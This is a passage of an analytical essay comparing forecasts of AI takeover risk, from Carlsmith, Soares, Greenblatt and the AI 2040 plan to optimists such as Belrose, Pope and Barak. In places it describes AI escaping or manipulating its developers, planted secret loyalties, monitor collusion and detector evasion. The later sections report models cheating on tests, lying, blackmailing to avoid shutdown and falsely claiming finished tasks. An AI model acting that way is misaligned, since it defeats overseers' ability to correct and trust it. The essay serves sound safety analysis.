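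Soares adds that alignment doesn't have to be extraordinarily hard for the world to fail. It only has to be too hard to finish in the time between one team having a sufficiently capable AGI and that team or another deploying one. If the work takes three years, there is time to finish it if the leading team waits and nobody catches up for five years, but not if a rival deploys after 18 months. His 95 percent estimate therefore depends on how long developers will wait as well as on how much work there is to do.

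He expects the period to be short. *AGI Ruin* suggests that within two years of one developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be too. Soares thinks extending the period would take more coordination than civilisation seems capable of. He also doesn't expect alignment to be solved before the period begins, or researchers to become much more careful once it does. Hoping that alignment will be easy sounds to him like hoping that one's code will have no bugs.

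Carlsmith expects years of useful research on systems that already have the relevant abilities, with help from steadily better AI tools. He also expects delays before advanced systems come into wide use, mostly because of regulation, bureaucracy and fear of new technology rather than any special concern about alignment. An army, for instance, wouldn't put its first advanced AI in charge of its nuclear weapons. He objects to imagining deployment as pressing a single button, because developers can extend a system's use gradually and withdraw it when they see problems. This argument is strong for problems that show up in limited use but weaker for a system that behaves well until it has enough power to resist withdrawal.

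### Covid as a warning shot

Soares's 95 percent for the third premise rests partly on doubts about warning shots. He calls Covid a 10-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicts that the world will largely ignore it. He doesn't expect permanent arrangements for producing vaccines quickly, or a worldwide end to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. He considers the benefits of this research very doubtful and says only a handful of academics defend it. If governments can't ban it, he sees little hope that they would restrain AI, which has large, visible benefits and is backed by companies with enormous sums at stake.

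Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but replied that the much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl provoked a strong public reaction. He imagined a rogue AI that attacked everyone with a biological weapon, killed 50 million people, and was stopped only when governments turned off the whole internet. He thought this could lead to research bans and even countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres.

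The Covid comparison is also imperfect because people disagree about whether research contributed to the pandemic, whereas in Carlsmith's example everybody would know that AI was to blame. Soares agrees that such an attack might change people's minds. But he thinks one is unlikely, because a system able to do that much damage could probably complete the attack.

His reason is that small improvements in thinking can produce very large improvements in results. A system that gets 90 percent of the way to designing a working nanomachine doesn't have a machine that is 90 percent as effective. AI could therefore pass quickly from being too weak to cause a disaster to being strong enough to kill everyone. Carlsmith answered that technologies often improve gradually even when the line between working and not working seems sharp. The first aeroplanes, for example, could fly only a few hundred feet.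 However, Carlsmith was already considering a higher probability that trillion-dollar damage would lead to full disempowerment, because he had some sympathy with the view that the range between the two is narrow.

If Soares is right about that range, his low opinion of governments matters less to this premise than it first appears, because even competent governments will rarely get a warning they can learn from and respond to.

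### How many things have to go right

Soares's other main criticism is that the form of Carlsmith's argument invites the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith checked his result by restating the premises as ways to avoid catastrophe, but this doesn't solve the problem, because any one of them is still enough to save humanity. A forecaster who gives each of the six an even chance will put survival at 98.4 percent in either version.

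Soares thinks survival requires several things to happen together. His examples are at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture that takes alignment seriously. Someone who gave these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent would put the chance of survival at only 22.5 percent, though Soares says these are not his own numbers. A forecaster therefore has to reconcile this list with the list of things that must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen.

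Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that all three conditions are necessary. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. Suppose humanity certainly survives if all three conditions hold, which has a probability of 22.5 percent. If it never survives otherwise, the risk is 77.5 percent, close to Soares's total. A 30 percent chance of surviving otherwise lowers the risk to 54 percent, and a 90 percent chance lowers it to about 8 percent, not far from Carlsmith's total. The two lists can thus lead to the same answer, and the disagreement is about humanity's chances of survival when some of the conditions are missing.

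Neither form is right for every argument. Carlsmith's example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, which does require several unlikely events. He thinks a good argument should also identify any common factor that makes its premises true together, and suggests general incompetence as one possibility. It would make careless deployment, ignored warnings and failed corrections all more likely. Carlsmith sees no similar link between how well people respond and how easy alignment is, since the first is a fact about people and the second about technology. If he is right, Soares's criticism applies most strongly to the parts of Carlsmith's estimate that depend on how people behave.

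Lifland pointed out that people have to avoid disaster every time a developer could cause one, so survival may require many successes, which favours Soares's form. But on each occasion, any one of a technical solution, a cautious developer or an agreement among rivals might be enough, which favours Carlsmith's.

### The three pillars model

A conversation with Soares inspired a model that shows how these kinds of protection can replace one another, although the finished version may differ considerably from what he had in mind. It assumes that deploying a misaligned AGI kills everyone, and describes three pillars that can prevent this:

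- Technical work: researchers find a way to align AGI and can tell whether it has worked.
- Deployment decisions: those who could deploy an unsafe system recognise the danger and hold back.
- Coordination: relations among developers and governments don't push anybody into deploying too early.

Humanity needs a combined score of about 100 points across three pillars to survive. It could score 33, 33 and 34, or 90 on one pillar and 5 on each of the others.

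Suppose researchers find a solution to alignment two years after the first developer could have deployed an AGI. This partial technical success is enough if the few leading developers agree to wait two years, but not if one deploys after six months because it has heard, perhaps wrongly, that a rival is about to. A complete solution that any laboratory could adopt without any disadvantage would require much less restraint. At the other extreme, the United States and China might each have an AGI that they know would destroy the world, and refuse to release it for 50 years until somebody solves the problem. Their caution would then make up for the near absence of technical progress and the lack of any agreement between them.

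If the score is 30 on each pillar, the total is 90 and humanity fails. Ten more points on any pillar would have been enough, so it makes no sense to attribute the shortfall to one of them. Dividing blame between the factors of a product raises the same difficulty, but here partial success on one pillar can also make up for partial failure on another.

The points are only an illustration, and they don't simply add up. A reliable way to read an AI's intentions would be a technical success and would also make deployment decisions much easier, because everyone could see which systems were unsafe. Progress on one pillar may also be a sign that the world is generally competent, in which case the others would do better too. Someone who gives each pillar a 10 percent chance of success therefore can't multiply the three probabilities to find the chance that all succeed.

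In these terms, MIRI thinks that all three pillars are very hard to achieve in practice, though not terribly hard in principle, and that a more competent civilisation might achieve them.

### Why MIRI wants to halt development

MIRI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can build it without destroying themselves. It thinks the technical work of alignment could take several generations of researchers. If that work is almost certain to fail in the time available, the risk depends almost entirely on whether people decide to build superintelligence.

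MIRI also places the important decision earlier than Carlsmith, who focuses on when a system leaves the laboratory. MIRI thinks a misaligned superintelligence could escape or manipulate people before anybody chose to release it. Developers could keep it harmless by isolating it underground without any connections, but then it couldn't do the work they are building it to do. MIRI therefore treats building the system and deploying it as almost the same step.

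Suppose, in the simple model, that there is a 95 percent chance that alignment stays unsolved and a 90 percent chance that, if it does, somebody builds superintelligence anyway. The risk is then 85.5 percent. Doubling the chance of a technical solution, from 5 to 10 percent, lowers the risk only to 81 percent, while halving the chance that somebody builds the system lowers it to about 43 percent, which favors a halt. But if a campaign for a ban could reduce that chance only from 90 to 85 percent, the risk would still be about 81 percent, no better than with the research. The argument for a halt therefore also requires that persuading governments be easier than making progress on alignment.

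MIRI's low opinion of AI companies is one reason it doesn't put its hopes in research. The book devotes a chapter, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", to the companies' methods, and the chapter's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 11*, discusses other alignment ideas and reasons for optimism. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would work, because it thinks few experts could recognise a safe solution, and whoever ran the programme would have to pick them out from many people with strong incentives to exaggerate the promise of their own ideas. MIRI calls this an organisational problem and not just a technical one. Its pessimism about the technical step is therefore partly about people, which makes its estimate even harder to split than Carlsmith's.

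MIRI's first priority is an "off switch", the ability to shut down advanced AI projects or enforce a general ban. Governments would have to track the relevant chips, restrict advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance who can order a shutdown. Action by the United States and a few allies would not be enough. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Because the two countries don't trust each other, much of the proposal is about verification.

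This is hard to reconcile with MIRI's earlier writing. *AGI Ruin* says that people can't just decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. Soares thought civilisation was incapable of the coordination needed even to extend the period before deployment, and a global ban would need at least as much coordination.

The positions don't strictly contradict each other. *AGI Ruin* made an exception for a complete worldwide stop to progress in hardware and software, and MIRI can consistently argue that a halt is necessary without thinking it likely. But the doubts about governments that raise Soares's estimate of the danger are also reasons to doubt that his organisation's remedy will work. A halt would also have to last. Yudkowsky warned in the essay that powerful developers who merely hold back together only postpone the deadline, because weaker ones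 will eventually be able to build the same thing.

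## Greenblatt's takeover estimates for five levels of political will

MIRI's case for a halt depends on how much safer people would be if governments cooperated. Christiano's estimates give a rough idea of the difference. He puts the risk of takeover at 50 percent if nobody tries to avoid it and 15 percent with realistic efforts. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) divides effort more finely, into five levels of political will.

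Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt ranked second out of 413 entries for the accuracy of his AI forecasts in 2025. That ranking covers only AI progress over a single year, so it is weak evidence of his ability to forecast takeover.

| Plan | Who backs the safety work | What they have to work with |
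|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years, heavy investment in safety, and a slow, controlled rise in AI abilities |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years of lead time |
| C | The leading AI company | Its own lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

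A developer's lead is also roughly how long it can pause for safety work before a rival overtakes it. Under Plan C, the company uses this time to prepare a quick and perhaps messy "handoff", in which people turn the remaining work over to AI systems. Under Plan D, the small team gets what safety research it can out of the AI and tries to make a handoff at least plausibly safe. Under Plan E, the main task is to create more political will.

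Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. His estimate for Plan D is about 45 percent, according to *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 post on which he gave feedback. The post describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by about 38 percentage points, or 84 percent.

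### The average over the five situations

The overall risk is the average of the risks in the five situations, weighted by the chance of each. As an invented example, if the chances of Plans A to E are 10, 10, 20, 40 and 20 percent, Plans A, D and E contribute 0.7, 18 and 15 percentage points. If the risks under Plans B and C are between 7 and 45 percent, those two plans add between 2.1 and 13.5 points, which brings the overall risk to between 36 and 47 percent.

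If every situation were as good as Plan A, the risk would be 7 percent, so 15 to 20 percent of the overall risk would remain. Weighting the five situations differently gives fairly similar results. If all five are equally likely, for example, the overall risk is 28 to 43 percent, and 16 to 25 percent of it would remain.

These figures, like Christiano's, combine the effects of restraint and research, because a stronger response also gives researchers more time. They therefore don't show that reckless deployment causes around four fifths of the danger and technical difficulty the rest.

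### What the extra time is for

Daniel Kokotajlo, the most pessimistic of Carlsmith's reviewers in the earlier table, thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. He explains why in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He says developers can't rely on tests to reveal hidden goals, will probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and may have to repeat some training with a different design. The safety measures themselves also take time.

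Kokotajlo expects that even a decade would be too short if humans did all the research. He hopes they can first build honest AI systems as capable as human experts. A billion of these, thinking 100 times faster than people, might then solve the rest in a few years.

On this view, a company following Plan C could spend its whole lead on safety and still run out of time. Much of the remaining risk under Plan C would come from rivals that wouldn't wait and governments that didn't restrain them.

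Suppose that under Plan D there is a 60 percent chance that alignment stays unsolved and, if it does, a 75 percent chance that somebody deploys a system that takes over. The risk of takeover is then 45 percent. Plan A could lower it to 7 percent by cutting the first chance to 14 percent and the second to 50 percent, in which case the agreement would work mainly by advancing alignment research. It could also reach 7 percent by cutting them to 56 and 12.5 percent, in which case the agreement would work mainly by stopping people from using systems they can't align.

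Some of the improvement may need neither new discoveries nor long delays. *The current bottleneck is political will* quotes Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris, who used to think that resolving misalignment would take fundamental new insights. He now has in mind about 40 measures that together would remove much of the problem, and none of them seems very hard. But he has also become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies will have the time or willingness to carry out. If he is right, much of the risk under Plan D comes from developers not using methods they already have. The post also says that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence robustly, so the measures may work only for weaker systems.

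### How much the difficulty of alignment adds

Greenblatt's figures also average over his uncertainty about how hard alignment is. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, whichever plan people follow. Both of the invented cases below then average to his estimates of 7 and 45 percent.

| Case | Plan | Risk if alignment is easy | Risk if alignment is hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
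| 1 | A | 2% | 12% | 7% |
| 1 | D | 20% | 70% | 45% |
| 2 | A | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| 2 | D | 5% | 85% | 45% |

The Shapley method from the first section gives 38 points to weak political will in both cases, because the average of what weak will adds in the easy and hard worlds has to equal 45 minus 7. But difficulty receives 30 points in case 1 and 47 in case 2. Under these assumptions, Greenblatt's figures therefore determine how much weak will contributes, but not whether it contributes more or less than difficulty.

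Difficulty and political will are probably related, though, since visible failures may frighten governments into a slowdown. Suppose that, in case 1, alignment is hard in 80 percent of the worlds that reach Plan A but in only 40 percent of those that stay with Plan D. The average risk would then be 10 percent under Plan A and 40 percent under Plan D. The gap would shrink from 38 points to 30, even though an agreement would reduce the risk in any particular world by as much as before, so comparing the averages would understate the value of cooperation.

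### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, has two endings that start from the same technology and differ only in what a fictional American company decides to do. The company has evidence, though not proof, that its most advanced system is misaligned. In one ending, it keeps using the system, which builds a more powerful successor, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, it withdraws the system and starts again with designs that are easier to monitor, and humanity survives.

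Keeping the system in use falls somewhere between misjudged and knowing deployment, since the people in charge have seen the warning signs but persuade themselves that they can manage the risk. Everything before that decision is the same in both outcomes, so it seems to account for the whole difference between extinction and survival.

But withdrawing the system saves people only because the researchers then succeed in aligning its replacements. Mowshowitz compares this ending to a desperate last throw in American football, which the authors let succeed to show that survival is possible in theory. If the replacements had a 50% chance of being misaligned without anyone noticing, withdrawing the system would only halve the risk.

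He says the authors expected the ending in which everyone dies. But the endings are illustrations, so nobody can use them to calculate how often withdrawal would work. Even in the better ending, a small group ends up with power that nobody can take back, which could itself be an existential catastrophe.

### The later Plan A and its probabilities

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan for avoiding both endings. *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland among its six authors.

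The plan starts with a deal between the United States and China. They ban using AI to speed up AI research at a runaway pace, and they require companies to publish what they are doing in their research data centres. The slower pace and the openness let other companies and countries catch up, so that no single project gains overwhelming power. Each government regulates its own companies, and the others can check its compliance. If alignment is still unsolved when the date arrives, the pause can continue.

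Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, calls it a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). 80,000 Hours reports that the team that wrote it puts the chance of something like it happening at between 5 and 20 percent. Kokotajlo expects a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen, and he thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the present race continues.

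Greenblatt has also revised his figures. A footnote in *The current bottleneck is political will* gives his estimates for *AI 2040* as about 19 percent under Plan A and 45 percent under Plan D. His estimate for Plan D is unchanged, but he is more pessimistic than before about what a strong response like Plan A can achieve. Moving from Plan D to Plan A now reduces the risk by 58 percent, compared with 84 percent in his earlier estimates. The footnote suggests that the larger reduction would require a nearly ideal version of Plan A.

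This changes the earlier calculation a good deal. With the same invented weights, a 75 percent risk under Plan E, and risks under Plans B and C now between 19 and 45 percent, the overall risk is 41 to 48 percent. If every situation were as good as Plan A, 39 to 47 percent of that risk would remain. The share of the risk that political will can remove therefore depends heavily on how well people would carry out an agreement.

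In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Greenblatt says the plan works reasonably well even if governments adopt only part of it or carry it out badly, because verification and openness help a lot by themselves. An agreement well short of the ideal can still be much safer than a race.

### Why some risk remains under Plan A

The remaining 7 or 19 percent reflects more than technical difficulty. Researchers could get alignment wrong, but a country could also cheat, regulators could approve a system based on a faulty safety case, or the deal could collapse before anyone has solved the problem.

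If the agreement has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 40 percent chance of collapsing within ten years. If the risk is 45 percent after a collapse and 1.5 percent otherwise, the total risk is 19 percent, almost all of it due to politics. The total would also be 19 percent if the agreement never collapsed but alignment research had a 19 percent chance of failing without anyone noticing.

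A collapse could also leave people worse off than if they had never made a deal. Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress, compares the chips that would pile up during a slowdown to dry tinder. Kokotajlo accepts that a later race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. To guard against this, the plan would let each side destroy the other's new data centres if the deal breaks down, either by fitting them with remote switches or by building them in third countries. This would return both sides roughly to where they were before the deal, if the threat works and doesn't itself start a war.

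Soares has a more basic objection, although he calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He expects people who work on alignment with the help of AI to convince themselves of wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be that modern methods can't produce a safe superintelligence and that everyone should back off, but he doubts that people would listen. Being able to extend the pause helps only if those in charge recognise that alignment is unsolved. Soares is in effect predicting that, after a decade of preparation, people would deploy AI in the mistaken belief that it was safe.

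He would prefer what *AI 2040* calls Plan S, a complete shutdown of work towards superintelligence. He thinks Plan A might lead there by producing evidence that persuades world leaders. *AI 2040* is sympathetic to the idea but argues that a shutdown would be hard to get people to accept and would become unstable over time. If an agreement has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60 percent chance of lasting 10 years but only a 28 percent chance of lasting 25. A longer pause is therefore better only if alignment needs the extra time, or if people can make the agreement much more durable.

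Other critics reject the premise, including the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the scenario implausible because he doubts that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. Anyone who agrees with him would put the risk under Plan D far below 45 percent, so there would be little risk for an international agreement to remove.

### Raising political will or working with what exists

In 2025 Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into making Plans C and D work better, and he stressed the importance of people inside AI companies. *The current bottleneck is political will* uses his estimates to argue for more advocacy, and criticises his framework for treating political will as fixed when advocates could change it. Its writer runs CeSIA, a think tank that does such advocacy, and acknowledges having a stake.

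Both conclusions fit the same risk figures. Suppose again that the chance of facing Plan D is 40 percent. A safety team that cut the risk under Plan D from 45 to 40 percent would lower the overall risk by 2 percentage points. Advocates who moved 5 points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower it by 1.9 points on Greenblatt's older figures and by 1.3 on the newer ones. His revision therefore makes advocacy look somewhat less valuable, unless changing governments' minds is easier than making a poorly supported safety team more effective.

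The post's evidence suggests raising political will won't be easy. It counts 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 percent, who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from only a handful in early 2023. Only about three have gone much further, for instance by introducing bills. Greater concern may not lead to greater safety either. The AI researcher Richard Ngo warns that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can encourage racing and the creation of new AI companies, as happened with OpenAI. The post argues in response that advocates now have concrete proposals.

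Greenblatt thinks Plan A is unlikely but worth pushing for. Progress can begin without a treaty, because moving from Plan D to Plan C requires only that the leading company be willing to use its lead of a few months to work on safety.

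## Optimists who see misuse and racing as the larger risk

Some researchers and writers take AI catastrophe seriously but don't expect alignment to fail, because they think ordinary training already produces systems that mostly do what people want. They worry more about what people will ask those systems to do, and about companies and countries rushing to deploy them.

### A chain of five protections

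In 2025 a blogger reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and rejected its near-certainty, putting the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6 percent. The review lists five things that could prevent this and gives each a probability, assuming the others have failed. The last two columns of the table follow from those probabilities.

| What could prevent takeover | Chance that it does | What it depends on | Risk left after this step | Total without this protection |
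|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | Technology and people's choices | 90% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary training produces aligned systems | 70% | Technical | 27% | 8.6% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods | 70% | Technical, given enough time and effort | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | People's response | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| AI proves unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | Limits of technology | 2.6% | 3.2% |

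If people build superintelligence, these answers imply a 9 percent chance that alignment fails and, if it does, a 32 percent chance of takeover. Most of the optimism therefore comes from expecting alignment to succeed. If alignment had a 90 percent chance of failing and the other answers stayed the same, the total chance of takeover would be 26 percent. By contrast, the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report thought alignment would probably be hard but were optimistic because they expected people to cope.

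The blogger trusts ordinary training because developers can reward good behaviour directly and in many situations, which evolution never did for humans. Today's models are mostly friendly, and the reasoning they write out before answering shows no serious plans for takeover. The 60 percent for near misses is based on the assumption that a weaker system would do something alarming before a stronger one could succeed, and that people would react as they did to Chernobyl. Elsewhere the review puts this step at roughly 50 percent, which would raise the total to 3.2 percent.

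The two technical steps are more doubtful, because the second matters only if the first has failed, and alignment would then be harder than the blogger expects. Yet several of the reasons for trusting better methods rest on techniques that developers already use in ordinary training, such as steering a system with rewards and reading its reasoning. If the chance of finding a better method after the first step fails were 30 percent instead of 70, the total would be 6 percent.

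The blogger separately gives about an 8 percent chance that AI will be used in the near future to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. If the two figures don't overlap, they add up to 10.6 percent, and three quarters of that comes from risks other than misaligned takeover. The review doesn't break the 8 percent into steps, so readers can't tell how much comes from coups and how much from weapons.

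### Why this total can't be set beside Carlsmith's

The blogger's estimate for misaligned takeover alone is about half of Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of 5 percent. The blogger's 10.6 percent is about twice Carlsmith's figure, but it includes misuse, which Carlsmith's leaves out.

Even that comparison understates the disagreement. Carlsmith gave a 48 percent chance that, by 2070, APS systems would be infeasible or people would have no strong incentive to build them. The blogger gives only a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. If people do build the systems, Carlsmith's answers imply a 9.9 percent risk and the blogger's 2.9 percent, so Carlsmith is more than three times as pessimistic about what happens next. (The systems also differ, since an APS system need not be superintelligent.)

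Carlsmith would have to add an estimate for misuse to turn his figure into a total for all AI catastrophes. If he thought misuse had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in the worlds that avoid his scenario, his total would be 6 percent. If he thought the chance was 8 percent, his total would be almost 13 percent, even though his opinion of alignment hadn't changed.

Counting different outcomes can change one person's estimate just as much. A participant in an online debate about AI optimism had put the risk below 5 percent, thinking mostly of extinction. About a year later, they put it nearer 20 percent, counting outcomes such as permanent totalitarian rule, even though they had become slightly more hopeful about the technical problem of alignment.

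### Belrose and Pope on easy control

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made an early version of the optimists' case in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent and called it a "tail risk". According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, Pope had recently won a $50,000 essay prize for arguing against the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's values could suddenly diverge from people's as its abilities grow.

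Belrose and Pope compare training an AI with raising a child. Parents can reward, punish and set an example, but they can't see or change the connections in a child's brain. Developers can read every number inside a model and adjust them all directly with gradient descent, the standard training procedure. If a model were secretly planning to kill its users, it would have to use some of its circuitry for the planning. Belrose and Pope think gradient descent would take that circuitry apart and reuse it for something that improves performance.

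Developers can also run an experiment many times and reset the model's memory after each run, so it can't adapt to what they are doing. Belrose and Pope expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next, even after AI becomes more capable than people.

Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion in *AGI Ruin*, because training cannot correct a hidden goal that causes no errors. The disagreement is partly about whether pursuing a hidden goal uses capacity that could have gone into better answers. If it does, training should weaken the goal, but if it uses almost none until the system is deployed, training would do little to remove it.

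Nate Soares objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that having all of a model's numbers is very different from understanding them, and that research into what they mean is slow. Pope replied that Soares had missed the point. Belrose explained elsewhere that the ability to adjust a model's circuitry directly is what matters, and that this doesn't require understanding it.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, raised two other objections. The first is that the essay relies on the properties of language models, while future AI may work more like a brain, and people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. The second is that a system that keeps learning while it works would change after each experiment, so developers couldn't repeat the test on the same system. Belrose denied that the argument depends on language models,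 and said developers could let a system learn in different environments and study the results.

Byrnes also objects that takeover would be likely even if a simple method of alignment existed, because some people wouldn't use it. They may want an AI that ruthlessly pursues a goal they share, think it wrong to make AI subservient, trust a safeguard that doesn't work, or just want to see what happens. The outcome then depends on whether defenders with aligned AI can stop the systems these people build. Byrnes leans towards thinking they can't, but is very uncertain.

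Belrose argued that good AIs could probably keep rogue ones under control, since good people have more or less kept dangerous people under control for thousands of years. A reader replied with the examples of the transatlantic slave trade and the genocide of Native Americans, in which nobody stopped the stronger side from doing enormous harm.

Belrose also said that the 1 percent excludes misuse. Pope described that danger in a separate 2023 essay and treated the ease of controlling AI as part of the problem. He expected governments, companies and rich people to become able to turn money directly into "extremely loyal intelligence". He thought a government could have AI read nearly all electronic messages and decide whom to imprison, probably without needing a model as capable as GPT-4. He also doubted that a society could recover once power was centralised enough.

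Belrose weakly expected defence to have the advantage over attack, mainly because she thought AI would centralise power. She hoped this centralisation would contain rogue systems, but Pope feared it.

### What researchers fear instead

Evidence from newer models has since made some alignment researchers more optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment research made no further progress.

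Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, argues that models learn from human writing what people consider good, and that further training easily pushes them towards it. He cites work by Cundy and Gleave, who trained detectors to spot lying from a model's internal activity and penalised the model whenever a detector fired. The share of lies fell from 25 to 5 percent. Garriga-Alonso had expected the model to learn to fool the detectors, but the detectors kept working.

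The dangers he would now work on include one person ruling forever, economic incentives that slowly leave people powerless, bioterrorism, and the suffering of animals and digital minds. He worries less about jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. He thinks companies can secure their software, and when he wrote he didn't believe language models helped bioterrorists much.

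Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks current models show "bounded misalignment". A model may cheat at a task or break a rule to finish it, but its failures still relate to the task. It doesn't pretend to do one thing while secretly pursuing another. Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, explains that this matters for safety because developers can use one model to watch another if the two don't share a secret aim. Three monitors that each catch 80 percent of failures would together catch 99.2 percent if they erred independently, but adding monitors would not help if they colluded.

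Barak doesn't rule out loss of control, but he is particularly concerned that a few people could use AI to take over a democracy. If things go badly, he thinks the most likely story is a "hot mess" with no single cause. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and an AI-assisted terrorist attack leads the United States to restrict new models to AI companies and the security services. China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and strikes first. Racing causes much of the harm in this scenario, which involves no successful AI rebellion or coup.

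Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, fits this group less well. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) calls himself more optimistic than ever, but his main fears are still technical. He thinks researchers are working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what today's models produce. Aligning superintelligence remains unsolved, and AI could improve so fast that little time is left to solve it. He also warns that making an evil version of Anthropic's model Claude would be "pretty easy", because the methods that improve a model's behaviour can also corrupt it.

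### Obedient systems in a few hands

If alignment is easy, the deployment step is also less dangerous, so the optimists are not simply moving the blame there from the technical failure step. The deployment step assumes that there is a misaligned system to release. *Success without dignity*, an essay on how humanity might avoid catastrophe without extraordinary competence, points out that if alignment is easy, aligned systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones and so help contain them.

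Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that somebody carelessly releases a misaligned system. If alignment is hard and nobody has aligned AI to help stop it, the system takes over in 60 percent of cases, so the risk of takeover is 48 percent. If alignment is easy and most developers have aligned AI, it takes over in only 5 percent of cases, and the same carelessness produces a 4 percent risk. If obedient systems also bring a 10 percent chance of catastrophic misuse, the total risk in the easy case is about 14 percent. Persuading every developer to test its systems properly would then remove at most 4 percentage points.

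Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes three ways misuse could lead to a seizure of power. Political or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few senior people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than humans at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons.

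The first route removes a protection that humans have always provided, because soldiers can refuse orders. Suppose a coup needs ten units and each commander independently has a 70 percent chance of obeying. All ten will obey only 3 percent of the time. Replacing them with machines that always obey removes this obstacle. Machines that can refuse are also a weaker check than they seem, because ten units running the same model will probably all make the same decision. If that model has a 70 percent chance of accepting the order, the coup goes ahead about 70 percent of the time.

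A secret loyalty is harder to classify, because the robots are aligned with the person who corrupted them but not with the government that bought them. The government would deploy them without detecting the loyalty, and finding it would take much the same tools as finding hidden goals of a system's own. So technical research could prevent some coups even if alignment turned out to be easy.

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen thinks the basic danger is that superintelligence gives power to whoever uses it and makes dangerous technologies easier to build. He warns that many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk.

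Racing increases the danger whether alignment is hard or easy. If it is hard, developers who fear a rival have less time to solve it. Even if it is easy, the same fear can lead companies to drop safeguards against misuse, and armies to adopt AI before courts and parliaments know how to oversee it. Optimism about alignment also depends partly on pace. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* says most of its hopes are much better founded if projects move cautiously than if they race.

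### Whether good behaviour will carry over to stronger models

The optimists' best evidence is that models have misbehaved less as they have become more capable. Early in 2025, Leike was nervous enough to write a memo to colleagues at Anthropic. At the time, models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on tests and lying, and most would blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

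Anthropic now measures this with automated auditing. One AI sets up a tempting situation and tries to make the model misbehave, and another judges the result. Leike reports large improvements between May and November 2025. Fairly simple extra training reduced one kind of misbehaviour, which included the blackmail, to almost zero. His team also checked whether the model was behaving well only because it recognised the tests. When they removed training data that had made it suspicious of tests, it became less suspicious and better behaved.

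Barak adds that current models are already good at long-term planning. An OpenAI model recently refuted an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture, and even a summary of its reasoning was 125 pages long. If scheming came automatically with the ability to make long plans, he would expect to see some sign of it.

A commenter on *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* thinks there are already signs of models plotting against users, though on a small scale. The commenter's example is that models sometimes falsely claim to have done a task as instructed, notice that this is untrue, and then make excuses instead of admitting it. Barak's essay appeared in July 2026, before most of that summer's incidents involving AI agents became public.

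EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* distinguishes people who expect to see problems and fix them as they arise from people who think the important problems will stay hidden until it is too late. Good behaviour by AI systems should persuade the first group much more than the second.

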